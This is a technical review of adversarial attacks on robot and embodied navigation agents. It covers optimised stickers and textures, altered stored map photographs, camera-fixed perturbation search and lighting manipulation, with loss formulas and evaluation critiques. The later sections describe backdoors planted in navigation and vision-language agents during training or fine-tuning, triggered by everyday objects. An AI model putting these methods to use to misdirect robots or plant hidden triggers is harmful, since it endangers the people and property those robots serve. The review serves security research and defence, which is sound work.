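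The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of 59 episodes. In 37 it took the sticker, and in the other three it took a knife in front of the sticker. In several episodes the robot saw the sticker, explored for some seconds and then came back for it, so it was acting on the stored label rather than a fresh look.

Iranmanesh and Liu made the attack easier by adding CLIP to the robot, whose original detector doesn't respond to text, and by placing each sticker nearer to the starting point than the real object. The 59 episodes were the only ones out of 1,199 in which the robot could get the right object to its destination without an attack, though it sometimes failed to put it down. The result is good evidence that a false label can persist in a map and control later actions, but it doesn't reliably show how often a sticker would fool an ordinary household robot. VLMaps might also respond to a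 written label on a chair because its embeddings share CLIP's space, although its encoder, LSeg, describes individual pixels, while this robot gave CLIP a cropped picture of each object.

### Altering the stored photographs instead

Islam and colleagues also made a robot mistake one thing for another, but they changed images and not objects. In LM-Nav, the outdoor robot system they attacked, each photographed place is a node in a graph, and CLIP matches the photographs with landmarks. For each landmark $l_i$ and place $v$, it computes the best score for a route that ends at $v$ after covering the first $i$ landmarks:

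$$Q(i,v)=\max\Big(Q(i-1,v)+P(v\mid l_i),\;\max_w\big[Q(i,w)-\alpha D(v,w)\big]\Big)$$

$P(v\mid l_i)$ is the probability that the photographs at $v$ show landmark $l_i$, $D(v,w)$ is the penalty for travelling between neighbouring places $v$ and $w$, and $\alpha$ is the weight on that penalty. The robot's destination is the place with the highest score after the last landmark.

To send the robot to a loading dock, for example, the attacker finds the shortest path there and selects the places along it that already look most like the landmarks, in the right order. The dock stands in for the last landmark. The attacker then changes each selected photograph $x_0$ by a small $\Delta x$ to reduce

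$$L=\tfrac12\,\|f(x_0+\Delta x)-f(x_{\mathrm{tg}})\|^2$$

where $f$ gives CLIP's embedding and $x_{\mathrm{tg}}$ is the target, here the text of the landmark. If another place still matches the landmark better, the attacker alters its photograph too, so that it resembles a picture with nothing like the landmark in it. The images changed by an average of only about two of 255 brightness levels, judging by the signal-to-noise ratios of 40 to 43 decibels that Islam and colleagues report.

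| | Larger graph (278 places) | Smaller graph (241 places) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Route ended somewhere other than the user's destination | 100% | 100% |
| Altered places matched the intended landmarks | 91.7% | 79.9% |
| Overlap with the attacker's route | 98.7% | 89.2% |
| Arrived at the attacker's destination | 90% | 30% |

With ten routes per graph, the last row means nine arrivals in one graph and three in the other. Islam and colleagues attribute the failures to the way LM-Nav adds up scores. Suppose the last landmark is a trailer. The altered photograph at the dock scores 0.9 for "trailer", but a photograph altered earlier on the route to look like a fire hydrant also scores 0.75. If travelling between the two subtracts 0.2, going on to the dock adds 0.7 and staying at the earlier spot adds 0.75, so the robot stops early. As with Yang and colleagues' repainted objects, disrupting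 the route was easier than choosing where it ended.

The detection test compares CLIP's embeddings of each photograph with and without added random noise. At a noise level of 0.00001, the test classed a photograph as altered if its embedding moved by more than 0.203. Its accuracy was 0.963, and its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.961. These figures imply almost no false alarms and about 7% of altered cases missed. Because the attack changes several photographs per route, the test would rarely miss all of them. Islam and colleagues warn that the right noise level may differ between datasets. An attacker who knows about the test could add noise while computing the changes, to make the altered embeddings less sensitive to it.

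The same sensitivity could weaken the attack when the attacker saves the altered photographs. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, saving a picture with the usual 256 levels per colour adds rounding errors of about 0.001, a hundred times larger than the noise in the test. Islam and colleagues don't discuss this possibility.

Getting access to the photographs may be harder still. *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (2025) considers robots that locate themselves by comparing what they see with a database of reference images. It argues that direct changes to the database are unlikely because an operator would probably make something so important read-only. Islam and colleagues say that their method could also be used to design physical objects and patterns, but they had not yet done so.

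### Agents built on newer multimodal models

VLMaps and the other three agents match images with words by comparing embeddings. Many agents in 2026 instead give their images to a model that can describe the scene and reason about it. Such a model may recognise that the "table" has a backrest and stands in front of a desk. But an attacker can still try to fool its image encoder, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, found models of this type particularly susceptible to imperceptible image changes. To attack them, Adversarial Object Fusion would need a loss that raises the probability of a wrong description rather than the similarity to a word.

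*AdvNav* provides the most relevant navigation results. It attacked MapGPT, an instruction-following agent, running on either GPT-4V (2023) or Qwen3-VL-32B (2025). Its pattern covers the camera image, so the results don't show what an altered chair would do. A black rectangle over part of the image made HAMT fail in 38.74% of its otherwise successful episodes, but made MapGPT fail in only 27.40% with GPT-4V and 17.78% with Qwen3-VL. Random noise over the whole image affected MapGPT more, causing failure in 76.92% of such episodes with GPT-4V and 58.76% with Qwen3-VL, compared with 19.10% for HAMT. The newer agents may therefore cope better when only part of the view is unreliable, as it would be with an altered chair. A pattern designed to look like something else could still do more harm than a black rectangle, since it gives the agent false information as well as hiding some.

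Attacks on objects also target newer models, but not during navigation. *On the Adversarial Robustness of 3D Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) alters the point clouds of single objects and tests whether models that take 3D input then name or describe them as something else. Because each object is shown alone, the model can't use the room or nearby furniture as context. Iranmanesh and Liu cite an attack called CHAI that optimised the wording and appearance of printed signs and misled a vehicle controlled by a vision-language model in more than 87% of real-world tests.

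None of these experiments tests an altered piece of furniture against a navigation agent that runs on a 2026 model. For closed models such as Gemini 4 Argon, the attacker would also have to compute the object on a different model, and Xie and colleagues' attack lost much of its effect under that condition.

A better model doesn't remove the risk from a persistent map if the agent never checks what it has stored. *VIRUS* (2026) describes this weakness in agents that search for objects without task-specific training, which store a vision-language model's observations in long-term memory without verifying them. Its attack is a backdoor that needs two triggers, so it isn't evidence about textures, but an agent with this weakness would also keep a mislabelled chair in its map. Looking at the object again on arrival and correcting the map would help when the attack fails at close range. Adversarial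 Object Fusion gives close views the most weight, so against this attack the agent may need a second model or the object's measured shape to find the mistake.

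## Point-goal agents and patterns fixed to the camera

In the standard PointNav task, a position sensor gives the agent the distance and direction to its goal after every step. The agent doesn't have to recognise a chair or a television, so a repainted object has fewer ways to mislead it. No published study appears to have optimised an object's texture against a PointNav agent, and Wang and colleagues list none in their safety survey. The evidence that these agents are vulnerable comes from perturbations fixed to the camera.

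### What the camera contributes

*Habitat* compares PointNav agents that had the same position sensor but different cameras. The tests took place in unfamiliar buildings from Matterport3D and from Gibson, another collection of scans with smaller buildings. After 75 million training steps, the agents had these success rates:

| Camera | Gibson | Matterport3D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62% | 35% |
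| Colour | 64% | 42% |
| Colour and depth | 80% | 53% |
| Depth | 89% | 69% |

The depth agent did better without colour. According to the paper, this is because PointNav only requires an agent to find free space, which depth images show directly. Colours vary so much between houses that an agent may learn details that don't apply elsewhere.

With more training, agents can navigate well using only colour images. In *DD-PPO* (2019), which presents a way to train agents on many graphics processors at once, a colour-only agent reached the goal in 99.1% of validation episodes, compared with 99.9% for a depth agent. The colour agent has to infer from the image where the floor ends and the furniture begins, so a texture could in principle make an open passage look blocked.

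That might only cause a detour. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents that had no camera. They reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes, about as often as a depth agent from an earlier study, by following walls and inferring from their own movement when they had hit something. Their routes were less efficient, with an SPL of 62.9% compared with the depth agent's 83.0%. An agent that, unlike these, has learned to rely on its camera may do much worse when the images become misleading.

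### Why paint doesn't change a depth image

In a simulator, the depth image $D$ depends on the camera's position $c$ and the shapes of the objects $s$, but not on their texture $x$:

$$D=g(s,c),\qquad \frac{\partial D}{\partial x}=0$$

If a policy receives only depth images and readings from a separate position sensor, the gradient of any attack loss with respect to the texture is zero, and the agent takes exactly the same route past a repainted sofa as past the original. A new object or an altered shape can still affect it. Real depth cameras can misread glossy, transparent or very dark surfaces, so a surface's appearance can matter outside simulation, but texture attacks exploit a different weakness.

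An agent's label doesn't always show whether it uses colour. "RGB-D" normally means colour plus depth, but the agent with that label in *DD-PPO* uses only depth.

Agents that do receive both can learn to depend mainly on depth. Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues (2021), in *RobustNav*, damaged the colour images in about 1,100 test episodes per task and left the depth images intact. The success rates were:

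| Colour image | PointNav, colour only | PointNav, colour and depth | ObjectNav, colour only | ObjectNav, colour and depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 98.82% | 98.54% | 31.05% | 35.62% |
| Out of focus | 75.89% | 99.09% | 5.02% | 19.18% |
| Speckle noise | 67.42% | 98.73% | 9.04% | 18.63% |
| Spatter on the lens | 33.58% | 98.91% | 6.76% | 21.10% |

Spatter is an unoptimised camera-fixed perturbation that imitates dirt or water drops. It caused the colour-only PointNav agent to fail in about two thirds of episodes but had no measurable effect on the agent with depth. Depth helped less in ObjectNav, probably because an agent still needs colour to recognise many objects.

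### A possible way in through odometry

Indoor robots rarely have a perfect position sensor. Many estimate their movement by comparing consecutive camera images, a technique called visual odometry. Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques for Embodied PointGoal Navigation*, update the estimated position of the goal relative to the robot, $\hat v_t$, after each step:

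$$\hat v_{t+1}=\hat H_t\,\hat v_t$$

Here $\hat H_t$ is the estimated movement. If the robot turns 30 degrees but the odometry network estimates 25, a goal 8 metres away appears about 0.7 metres from its true position. The error persists after the robot has left the room, because each later update starts from the wrong estimate.

Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues (2022), in *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?*, built an agent whose policy sees only depth but whose odometry network sees both colour and depth. With a perfect position sensor, the agent succeeded in 99.8% of episodes despite noise in its camera and movements. With odometry instead, it succeeded in 94% of episodes in a public benchmark, where it had to stop within 0.36 metres of the goal. The pattern on a sofa couldn't influence the policy directly, but it might distort the odometry and so shift the agent's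 estimate of where the goal is.

Patterns fixed to the camera have not been tested on a PointNav agent. The closest result comes from Nemcovsky and colleagues, who placed adversarial patches at fixed positions in simulated and real scenes. According to *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023), the patches caused large errors in a visual odometry system's estimate of the distance travelled. This shows that the odometry system is vulnerable, but it doesn't show that an agent using it would miss its goal.

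The agent built by Partsey and colleagues might be harder to attack for two reasons. Its odometry network receives the action the robot has just tried to take as an input, so it has less need to infer the movement from the images. It also averages its estimates over mirrored copies of each image pair and, for turns, copies in reverse order. A texture would have to mislead the network on most of these versions.

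### One pattern for every frame

The main attack on PointNav agents comes from *Consistent Attack* (Ying, Qiaoben and colleagues, 2023). They computed a single pattern $\delta$ and added it to every image the agent received. The safety survey cites this attack as an example from object-goal navigation, but *Consistent Attack* tested it only on PointNav.

Researchers had already found single patterns that fool an image classifier on most images, known as universal adversarial perturbations (UAPs). The simplest way to use one on a navigation agent is to record ordinary episodes and look for a pattern that makes the agent's preferred actions less likely. This runs into the closed-loop problem. Ying and colleagues instead minimised the reward that the agent collects while the pattern is in place:

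$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;J(\delta)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t+\delta)$$

Here $s_t$ is the agent's observation, $r_t$ is its reward at step $t$, mostly for getting closer to the goal, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count less. The attacker runs the agent with the current pattern, records $m$ episodes and estimates the gradient as

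$$\nabla_\delta J\approx\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_t w_{i,t}\,\nabla_\delta\log\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}+\delta)$$

They then change the pattern in the opposite direction, run the agent again and repeat.

The attack has two variants, which differ in the weight $w_{i,t}$:

- **Reward UAP** uses the discounted reward the agent collects from step $t$ onwards. If an action leads towards the goal, the attack makes it less likely. The attacker can also estimate this weight with the agent's own value function.
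- **Trajectory UAP** uses $\gamma^{T-t}$ if the episode ends at the goal after $T$ steps, and zero if it doesn't. The attacker only needs to know whether the agent arrived.

With $\gamma=0.99$, for example, the last action of a successful 100-step episode has a weight of about 1, and the first has a weight of about 0.37. Failed episodes contribute nothing to Trajectory UAP, so the pattern stops improving once every sampled episode fails. Reward UAP can still use failed episodes to improve the pattern, because the agent gets closer to the goal in some than in others.

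Ying and colleagues attacked publicly released agents, using their gradients and only five sampled episodes per pattern. These are the success rates:

| Agent and buildings | No attack | Simple UAP | Reward UAP | Trajectory UAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour, Habitat test scenes | 52% | 13% | 16% | 5% |
| Colour, Gibson | 83% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Colour, Matterport3D | 51% | 0% | 1% | 2% |
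| Depth, Habitat test scenes | 93% | 48% | 49% | 49% |
| Depth, Gibson | 92% | 44% | 9% | 5% |
| Depth, Matterport3D | 80% | 4% | 2% | 1% |

The new variants made the most difference against the depth agent in Gibson. In most other tests, the simple pattern did almost as much damage. Ying and colleagues report that Trajectory UAP was the strongest attack on almost every measure in Gibson and Matterport3D. That is true for the depth agents, but the colour agent in Matterport3D succeeded more often under Trajectory UAP than under either of the other two patterns.

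The number of episodes the attacker samples also affects the results. With 15 episodes instead of five, Reward UAP lowered the depth agent's success rate in the Habitat test scenes to 16%, while the rate stayed at 47% and 49% under the other two attacks.

Under attack, the colour agents did far worse than *Habitat*'s camera-free agents, which succeeded in 62% of Gibson episodes and 35% of Matterport3D episodes. The comparison is rough because the agents and test sets differ, but it suggests that misleading images can harm navigation much more than having no images.

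The perturbation budgets are hard to interpret because the paper limits the root-mean-square change per value to 0.5 for colour and 0.03 for depth without giving the scale of those values. If colour runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.5 could turn a mid-grey image black or white, but if it runs from 0 to 255, nobody would see the difference. If depth runs from 0 to 1 and covers 10 metres, 0.03 would correspond to 30 centimetres. The paper also doesn't compare its patterns with random noise of the same strength, and that comparison would matter a great deal if the colour changes were large.

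The depth results have no equivalent in a texture attack, since paint can't add a pattern to a depth image. The colour results are more relevant, but they assume the attacker can add any value to any pixel. Ying and colleagues suggest putting a patch on the sensor, but a transparent sticker would mostly filter light and would be too close to the lens to be in focus, so it couldn't reproduce a finely detailed pattern.

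Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, tested camera-fixed patterns on a real robot, a small rover whose neural network turns camera images into steering commands. They placed circles of noise in the parts of the image that most influenced steering, using the same circles for a varied set of views. They used an evolutionary search to look for patterns that changed the steering a lot while altering few pixels. The search had a median success rate of 70.0%, compared with 50.0% when it used a single image and no information about which regions mattered.

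When Sohail and colleagues tried a subset of the patterns on the physical rover, 95% of those that had caused a failure in simulation also caused one there. However, the simulation had predicted only 67% of the physical failures. This is good evidence that camera-fixed patterns can transfer to a real robot, although this rover had no goal coordinate it could use to correct its course.

### Noise evolved from the agent's behaviour

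*AdvNav*, the July 2026 attack on instruction-following agents, uses Perlin noise, which varies smoothly in brightness and colour and looks like haze or dust on the lens. A few numbers determine the pattern, so a genetic algorithm has far less to search than if it chose every pixel.

In each round, the attacker adds each of ten candidate patterns separately to the best noise found so far and runs the whole episode with each result. If the most harmful of these does more harm than the current noise, it becomes the new noise. Otherwise the attacker keeps the current noise and subtracts patterns in the next round instead of adding them. The algorithm then combines and mutates the two best patterns to produce new candidates.

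Two scores measure the harm. The route score rises when the agent stops farther from the goal or takes a less efficient path:

$$\mathcal G=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Norm}(\Delta\mathrm{NE})-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Norm}(\Delta\mathrm{SPL})$$

NE is the final distance from the goal, $\Delta$ is the change from the unaltered episode, and Norm puts both measures on a similar scale. The action score compares the probability of the correct action, $z_t^{\mathrm{opt}}$, with that of the likeliest wrong one, $z_t^{\mathrm{sec}}$:

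$$\mathcal R=\sum_t\big(z_t^{\mathrm{sec}}-z_t^{\mathrm{opt}}\big)$$

Suppose the agent gives the correct doorway a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.3. If some noise changes these to 0.50 and 0.45, the agent still takes the correct doorway and the route score stays the same. But that step's contribution to the action score rises from −0.30 to −0.05, so the action score shows that the search is making progress.

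Although the attack is black-box, the attacker can still

- replace the agent's camera images;
- run the same episode up to 200 times, in 20 rounds of ten candidates;
- read the probability of every available action;
- obtain the final navigation scores, which depend on the goal and the shortest path;
- compare each action with the correct one.

The probabilities contribute most to the attack's success. In a test on HAMT, the attack succeeded on 45 of 94 instructions when it used both scores, 43 with only the action score and 29 with only the route score, while random search succeeded on 22. These counts are inferred from the reported percentages. An agent that returns only its chosen direction would therefore be considerably harder to attack in this way.

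The ASR in *AdvNav* is the share of instructions that the agent completes with clean images but fails with the noise. HAMT, tested on 2,349 instructions in 11 unfamiliar buildings, had an ASR of 49.70%. MapGPT, tested on 165 instructions, had an ASR of 65.96% with Qwen3-VL and 87.30% with GPT-4V.

The result for HAMT is the most reliable. The percentages for MapGPT are consistent with 62 of 94 instructions with Qwen3-VL and 55 of 63 with GPT-4V, so each has a margin of error of eight to ten percentage points. Gaussian noise, with its strength tuned by a similar search, did nearly as well on MapGPT, and the gaps of seven and ten points could be due to chance.

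A language model may also give different answers to the same images. If MapGPT would complete an instruction in 90% of repeated attempts, it would have an 88% chance of failing at least once in 20 attempts, even with clean images. A search that keeps the most harmful of many attempts could count such a failure as an effect of the pattern. The reported percentages imply that the number of instructions MapGPT completed with clean images varied between comparisons, which suggests that this concern is real. Repeating the unaltered episodes as often as the attacked ones would show how much of the ASR comes from chance.

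### Exposure over an episode

A camera-fixed pattern can affect much more of an episode than a scene-fixed one. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps, and a sofa with a scene-fixed pattern is visible in 20 of them and fills 10% of the image on average. The sofa's altered pixels add up to two full images, while a camera-fixed pattern alters all 100 images.

The number of affected steps matters as well as the area. If an altered image had a 2% chance of changing the agent's action at each step, the chance of at least one changed action would be 87% over 100 steps and 33% over 20.

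Memory can extend the effect of a scene-fixed perturbation, even in agents that don't store earlier views or a map. Wijmans and colleagues found that recurrent PointNav agents without cameras kept improving until their memory covered about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of travel. But the agents tended to forget detours that didn't matter for reaching the goal. If agents with cameras do the same, a texture that causes a detour might have no influence once the agent is back on course.

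PointNav agents are especially likely to recover because, once the sofa is out of view, the next images are clean and the position sensor still gives the correct direction. The sensor may also protect them from attacks meant to make them stop early. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that damaged images made ObjectNav agents stop too soon, but this was not a significant problem for PointNav agents. An agent with a pattern on its camera gets the same correct direction but no clean images, which helps explain how Ying and colleagues could bring success rates close to zero.

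Constant exposure also helps the defender. A pattern that stays in the same place while the scene changes will show up if an operator averages many frames. The agent may be able to adapt, too. With spatter on the lens, about 166,000 steps of further training raised the colour-only PointNav agent's success rate from 33.58% to 91.81%. Nobody appears to have tried this with an optimised pattern, and an attacker could respond by computing a new one.

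### Why the success rates can't be ranked

Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 episodes without an attack and only 30 of those 60 with one, and still fails the other 40. Its SR falls by 30 percentage points, its failure rate under attack is 70%, and its ASR, as *AdvNav* defines it, is 50%. The published figures differ in the same way:

| Attack | Where the pattern is | Reported result | What the figure counts |
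| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues | On a television | 98.35% | Single views in which the detector misses the television, including those it would miss anyway |
| Yang and colleagues | On one object | 75.98% | Episodes in which HAMT stops at the object, after the researchers have moved it there |
| Ying and colleagues | In every image | SR falls from 83% to 1% | All Gibson episodes for the colour agent |
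| *AdvNav* | In every image | 49.70% | Episodes that HAMT completes without the attack but fails with it |

The figures are still hard to compare after conversion to the same unit. Ying and colleagues' attack eliminated about 99% of the colour agent's successes in Gibson and 47% of the depth agent's in the Habitat test scenes. The 47% is close to the 49.70% for HAMT, but the tasks, agents and budgets all differ. Ying and colleagues also used one pattern for many episodes, whereas *AdvNav* evolves a new one for each instruction.

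HAMT is the only agent that has been tested against both kinds of attack. Camera-fixed noise made it fail about half of the episodes it would otherwise have completed, while the scene-fixed attack on its route reduced its successes by about 35%. These figures can't be compared directly, because the scene-fixed attack used the agent's gradients, took place in buildings where HAMT had trained, and guaranteed a close view of the object. It was also designed to send the agent to a particular place, not just to make it fail.

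A fair comparison would use the same agent, episodes and attacker knowledge for both attacks. Researchers could also test a camera-fixed pattern that appears only when the altered object would be in view and covers the same share of the image. The difference between this version and the full pattern would measure the effect of exposure. Any remaining gap between this version and the repainted object would come mostly from the difficulty of making a pattern work on a real surface seen from changing angles and distances.

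## Ordinary objects and lighting as attacks

A suitcase in a hallway can make a robot miss its goal without any special pattern on it. "Object attack" can therefore mean several things, and they require very different kinds of access:

| What the attacker does | What the attacker needs | Effect on an agent with normal training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives an existing object an optimised surface | Usually the agent's weights and a 3D model of the scene | Misleads the agent if the pattern works from the angles it sees |
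| Adds or moves an ordinary object | Access to the room | Blocks the agent's path or confuses it |
| Trains the agent to react to an ordinary object | Control over the agent's training | None |

Chen and colleagues optimised the patch they put on a television. Far fewer experiments have used ordinary objects than optimised surfaces, and most of the experiments with ordinary objects were not designed to attack an agent.

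### Objects in the way

In *Navigating Beyond Instructions*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when something blocks the route in a user's instruction. They closed one, two or three passages along each route in the R2R dataset, always leaving another way round. They then used an image generator to paint an object, such as a chair, suitcase, potted plant or dog, into the panoramas at both ends of each closed passage.

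These are the success rates of two instruction-following agents in unfamiliar buildings:

| Closed passages | HAMT | DUET |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 65% | 72% |
| One | 34% | 44% |
| Two | 22% | 31% |
| Three | 16% | 23% |

Closing one passage lowered HAMT's success rate from 76% to 41% in buildings where it had trained, a relative drop of 46%. Yang and colleagues' optimised textures caused a relative drop of about 35%, also in familiar buildings. The episodes and aims differed, but an ordinary suitcase may do at least as much damage as a sofa with an optimised texture. However, the suitcase has to be on the robot's route, so the attacker has to know or guess where the robot will go.

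Most of the harm probably comes from the closed passage rather than the object's appearance. The agent has to leave the route in its instruction, and the average path grows from about six viewpoints to eight. Hong and colleagues also trained agents on blocked routes, with and without the painted objects. With one closed passage, DUET succeeded in 68.5% of episodes when it could see the objects and 60.5% when the passage was closed but looked open, so seeing the obstacle helped. There is no such comparison for agents with ordinary training, so the objects might still confuse them.

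Training on blocked routes removed much of the weakness. With the best training method, DUET succeeded in 67%, 65% and 63% of episodes with one, two and three closed passages, and still in 72% with none closed.

Objects that leave the route open may do no harm. *MOPA* (2023) tested an agent that had to find three objects in turn, with and without extra objects in the building. The agent succeeded in 85% of episodes with the extra objects and 86% without them on one set of episodes, and in 81% either way on another. But this agent received the true category of every object, so it could not mistake an extra object for its goal. An agent with an ordinary detector might mistake a dark microwave for a television.

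The evidence on moving furniture is thinner still. Yeo, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents*, had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, examine a map of an agent's route and then move or rotate the furniture, one piece at a time, to make the task harder. A separate program stopped each piece before it hit anything. The aim was to create useful training houses, but the rule for choosing the next house $e_{t+1}$ would suit an attacker equally well:

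$$e_{t+1}=\arg\min_{e'}R(\pi_t,e')$$

Here $R$ is the performance of the agent's current policy $\pi_t$ in house $e'$, and the search is limited to houses where the task is still possible. In one example, the agent found a refrigerator in the original house but not in a rearranged one, starting from the same position. Yeo and colleagues give no failure rates and leave a full evaluation to future work. One failure is weak evidence, especially because their agent, SPOC, fails almost half of its object searches in unaltered houses, judging by the percentages in a later lighting test.

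A proper test would need a control like the one in *EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a study of robot arms. The study uses 143 sets of three scenes, each set built from the same objects. In one set, a robot has to clear a desk. The safe scene is an ordinary layout, the "trap" scene has a heavy object resting on the thing the robot will remove, and the "null-trap" scene has the heavy object beside it. Across seven models, the robot caused a hazard in 78.6% to 92.9% of trap scenes but in at most 1.4% of null-trap scenes, so the unusual layout alone was not the problem.

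The rates are high partly because the researchers kept only traps that the robot's normal action would set off. The rates mainly show that the robots rarely changed their plans. A similar navigation test could put a suitcase in the middle of a hallway in one scene and against the wall in another. If the agent failed only in the first scene, the blocked path would be the cause, but if it failed in both, the suitcase itself would be confusing it.

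### A yoga ball that makes the agent stop

An ordinary object can also trigger a backdoor, which is behaviour that an attacker planted in the agent during training. He, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a yoga ball, a wall painting and a door as triggers in *Everyday Object Meets Vision-and-Language Navigation Agent via Backdoor*. Their agents followed instructions normally until a trigger came into view, and then stopped.

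The attack requires full access to the training data and training process. He and colleagues imagine an attacker who trains a compromised agent and uploads it to a public platform, where others download and use it. A yoga ball has no special effect on an agent trained without tampering.

They pasted photographs of the trigger into 20% of the training data and changed all three stages of training:

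1. In pretraining, the image encoder learned to represent a view with the ball in much the same way as the word "Stop".
2. In imitation learning, where the agent copies correct routes, stopping became the correct action whenever the ball was in view.
3. In reinforcement learning, the agent earned a reward for stopping at the ball and a penalty for moving on.

The pretraining stage uses two losses:

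$$L_{\mathrm{anc}}=1-\cos\big(f_{\mathrm{ball}},f_{\mathrm{Stop}}\big),\qquad L_{\mathrm{con}}=1-\cos\big(f_{\mathrm{clean}},f^{\,0}_{\mathrm{clean}}\big)$$

$L_{\mathrm{anc}}$ pulls the features of a view with the ball, $f_{\mathrm{ball}}$, towards those of the word "Stop". $L_{\mathrm{con}}$ keeps the features of an ordinary view, $f_{\mathrm{clean}}$, close to what they were before the attack, $f^{\,0}_{\mathrm{clean}}$. Without $L_{\mathrm{con}}$, the encoder can satisfy $L_{\mathrm{anc}}$ by moving the features of every view towards those of "Stop", and the agent then can't distinguish views with the ball from views without it.

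Tests on HAMT show why the attacker needs to control every stage:

| What the attacker changed | Stopped at the ball | Normal success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation learning only | 75% | 57.34% |
| Also pretraining, with $L_{\mathrm{anc}}$ alone | 2% | 40.05% |
| Also pretraining, with both losses | 100% | 56.04% |
| The same, followed by ordinary reinforcement learning | 73% | 66.52% |
| The same, followed by altered reinforcement learning | 100% | 66.18% |

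Ordinary reinforcement learning weakened the backdoor because it rewarded the agent for continuing to its goal. A user who further trained a downloaded agent might therefore weaken a backdoor by accident, although the backdoor here would still work in most cases.

The backdoored agents were hard to distinguish from normal ones by their success rates. HAMT succeeded in 65.90% of episodes in unfamiliar buildings without a backdoor, and in 65.15% to 66.18% with one. A second agent, RecBert, succeeded in 60.58% without a backdoor and 59.54% to 61.40% with one. The backdoored versions of both agents stopped every time at each of the three triggers.

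With the yoga ball backdoor, HAMT's average final distance from its goal rose from 3.70 to 5.85 metres, although its success rate and path length barely changed. The other two triggers had no such effect, so the increase may be a misprint. If the increase is real, the failed episodes ended much farther from the goal, and an operator might notice.

The perfect scores also come from few independent cases. He and colleagues moved the agent along the correct route to make sure it met the trigger. They tested the yoga ball with 52 instructions, but people wrote only 12 of these, and ChatGPT reworded them to make the other 40. Twelve successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. A broader test, with the ball pasted into views along 99 other routes, gave a success rate of 97%.

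Every house has doors, so if the agent had learned to stop at any door, its normal success rate would have collapsed. It must have learned to recognise the particular door used as the trigger, so an attacker needs a photograph of the actual object or has to bring a matching one. The tests don't directly measure how often the agent stops for a different ball or door.

In a later study, *BEAT*, Zhan, Ha and colleagues (2025) used objects such as a knife or a vase as triggers for household agents built on vision-language models. After ordinary fine-tuning, the agents showed the planted behaviour in up to 80% of cases without a trigger. The researchers corrected these false alarms by training on pairs of views that differed only in whether the trigger was present. The agents then carried out the attacker's plan, such as putting the knife on the sofa, in up to 80% of attacks. These plans averaged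 nine steps, so a backdoor can do more than stop an agent.

Zhan and colleagues also planted a backdoor in GPT-4o, whose weights are not public, through the kind of fine-tuning service that developers sell to customers. The attacker still has to supply the fine-tuned model that the victim uses. Inspecting the building won't reveal the attack, because nothing in it looks wrong, so the buyer of a robot has to know where its model came from.

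### Changing the lights

Li and colleagues changed the brightness of the whole scene and left its objects unchanged. Their attack uses a single simulated room light, whereas the earlier light attacks in the survey by Wang and colleagues used projectors, lasers or electromagnetic interference. The attacker doesn't need the agent's weights. The search changes only the scene, unlike the one in *AdvNav*, which alters the camera images.

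In the static version of the attack, the brightness stays the same throughout an episode. The attacker runs the whole episode twice, once with the light slightly brighter and once slightly darker, and scores each run with

$$J=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{t}{T}\,\|p_t-G\|$$

where $p_t$ is the agent's position at step $t$, $G$ is the goal and $T$ is the number of steps. In a three-step episode with distances of 6, 4 and 2 metres, $J$ is about 6.7. Ending two metres farther away adds 2 to the score, while starting two metres farther away adds only 0.67, because an agent can often correct an early mistake. The attacker moves the brightness in the direction with the higher score, occasionally tries the opposite direction, and stops as soon as the agent fails.

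The dynamic version starts from the brightness the static search found and switches the light on and off. Before each step, the attacker checks what the agent would do with the light on and with it off, then chooses the setting that would leave the robot facing farther away from the goal. For example, if the robot would face 20 degrees away from the goal with the light on and 50 degrees away with it off, the attacker turns the light off. The angle is a rough guide to whether the robot is off course, since a robot may have to face away from its goal to leave a room.

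Li and colleagues tested SPOC, which learned by imitating shortest paths, and FLaRe, a version of SPOC with further reinforcement learning. The tasks were to find an object (ObjectNav), to find and pick one up (Fetch), and to visit every room (RoomVisit). The table gives the attack success rate, counted over the episodes that the agent completed normally:

| Attack | SPOC, ObjectNav | SPOC, Fetch | SPOC, RoomVisit | FLaRe, ObjectNav | FLaRe, Fetch | FLaRe, RoomVisit |
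| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One random brightness | 23.23% | 75.00% | 23.75% | 12.20% | 17.27% | 15.08% |
| Searched wall textures | 54.90% | 87.50% | 50.62% | 37.57% | 53.98% | 45.53% |
| Searched constant brightness | 60.38% | 100% | 52.44% | 47.27% | 68.81% | 57.48% |
| Searched brightness with switching | 96.23% | 100% | 70.73% | 52.73% | 93.58% | 74.80% |

The search tries many settings in each episode, while the random baseline tries one. If each random brightness had an independent 23% chance of making SPOC fail an object search, four tries would cause at least one failure in about 65% of episodes, more than the static search achieved. The real figure would be lower because some episodes are surely harder to disrupt than others, but a fair baseline would still try as many random settings as the search does.

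Ordinary failures may also inflate the results, as they may have for MapGPT in *AdvNav*. The ObjectNav percentages for SPOC are consistent with 23 of 99, 56 of 102 and 64 of 106 episodes, so the number of episodes it completed under normal lighting probably varied between comparisons. The perfect score on Fetch may also come from only a few episodes, since round figures like 75% and 87.5% suggest a small total.

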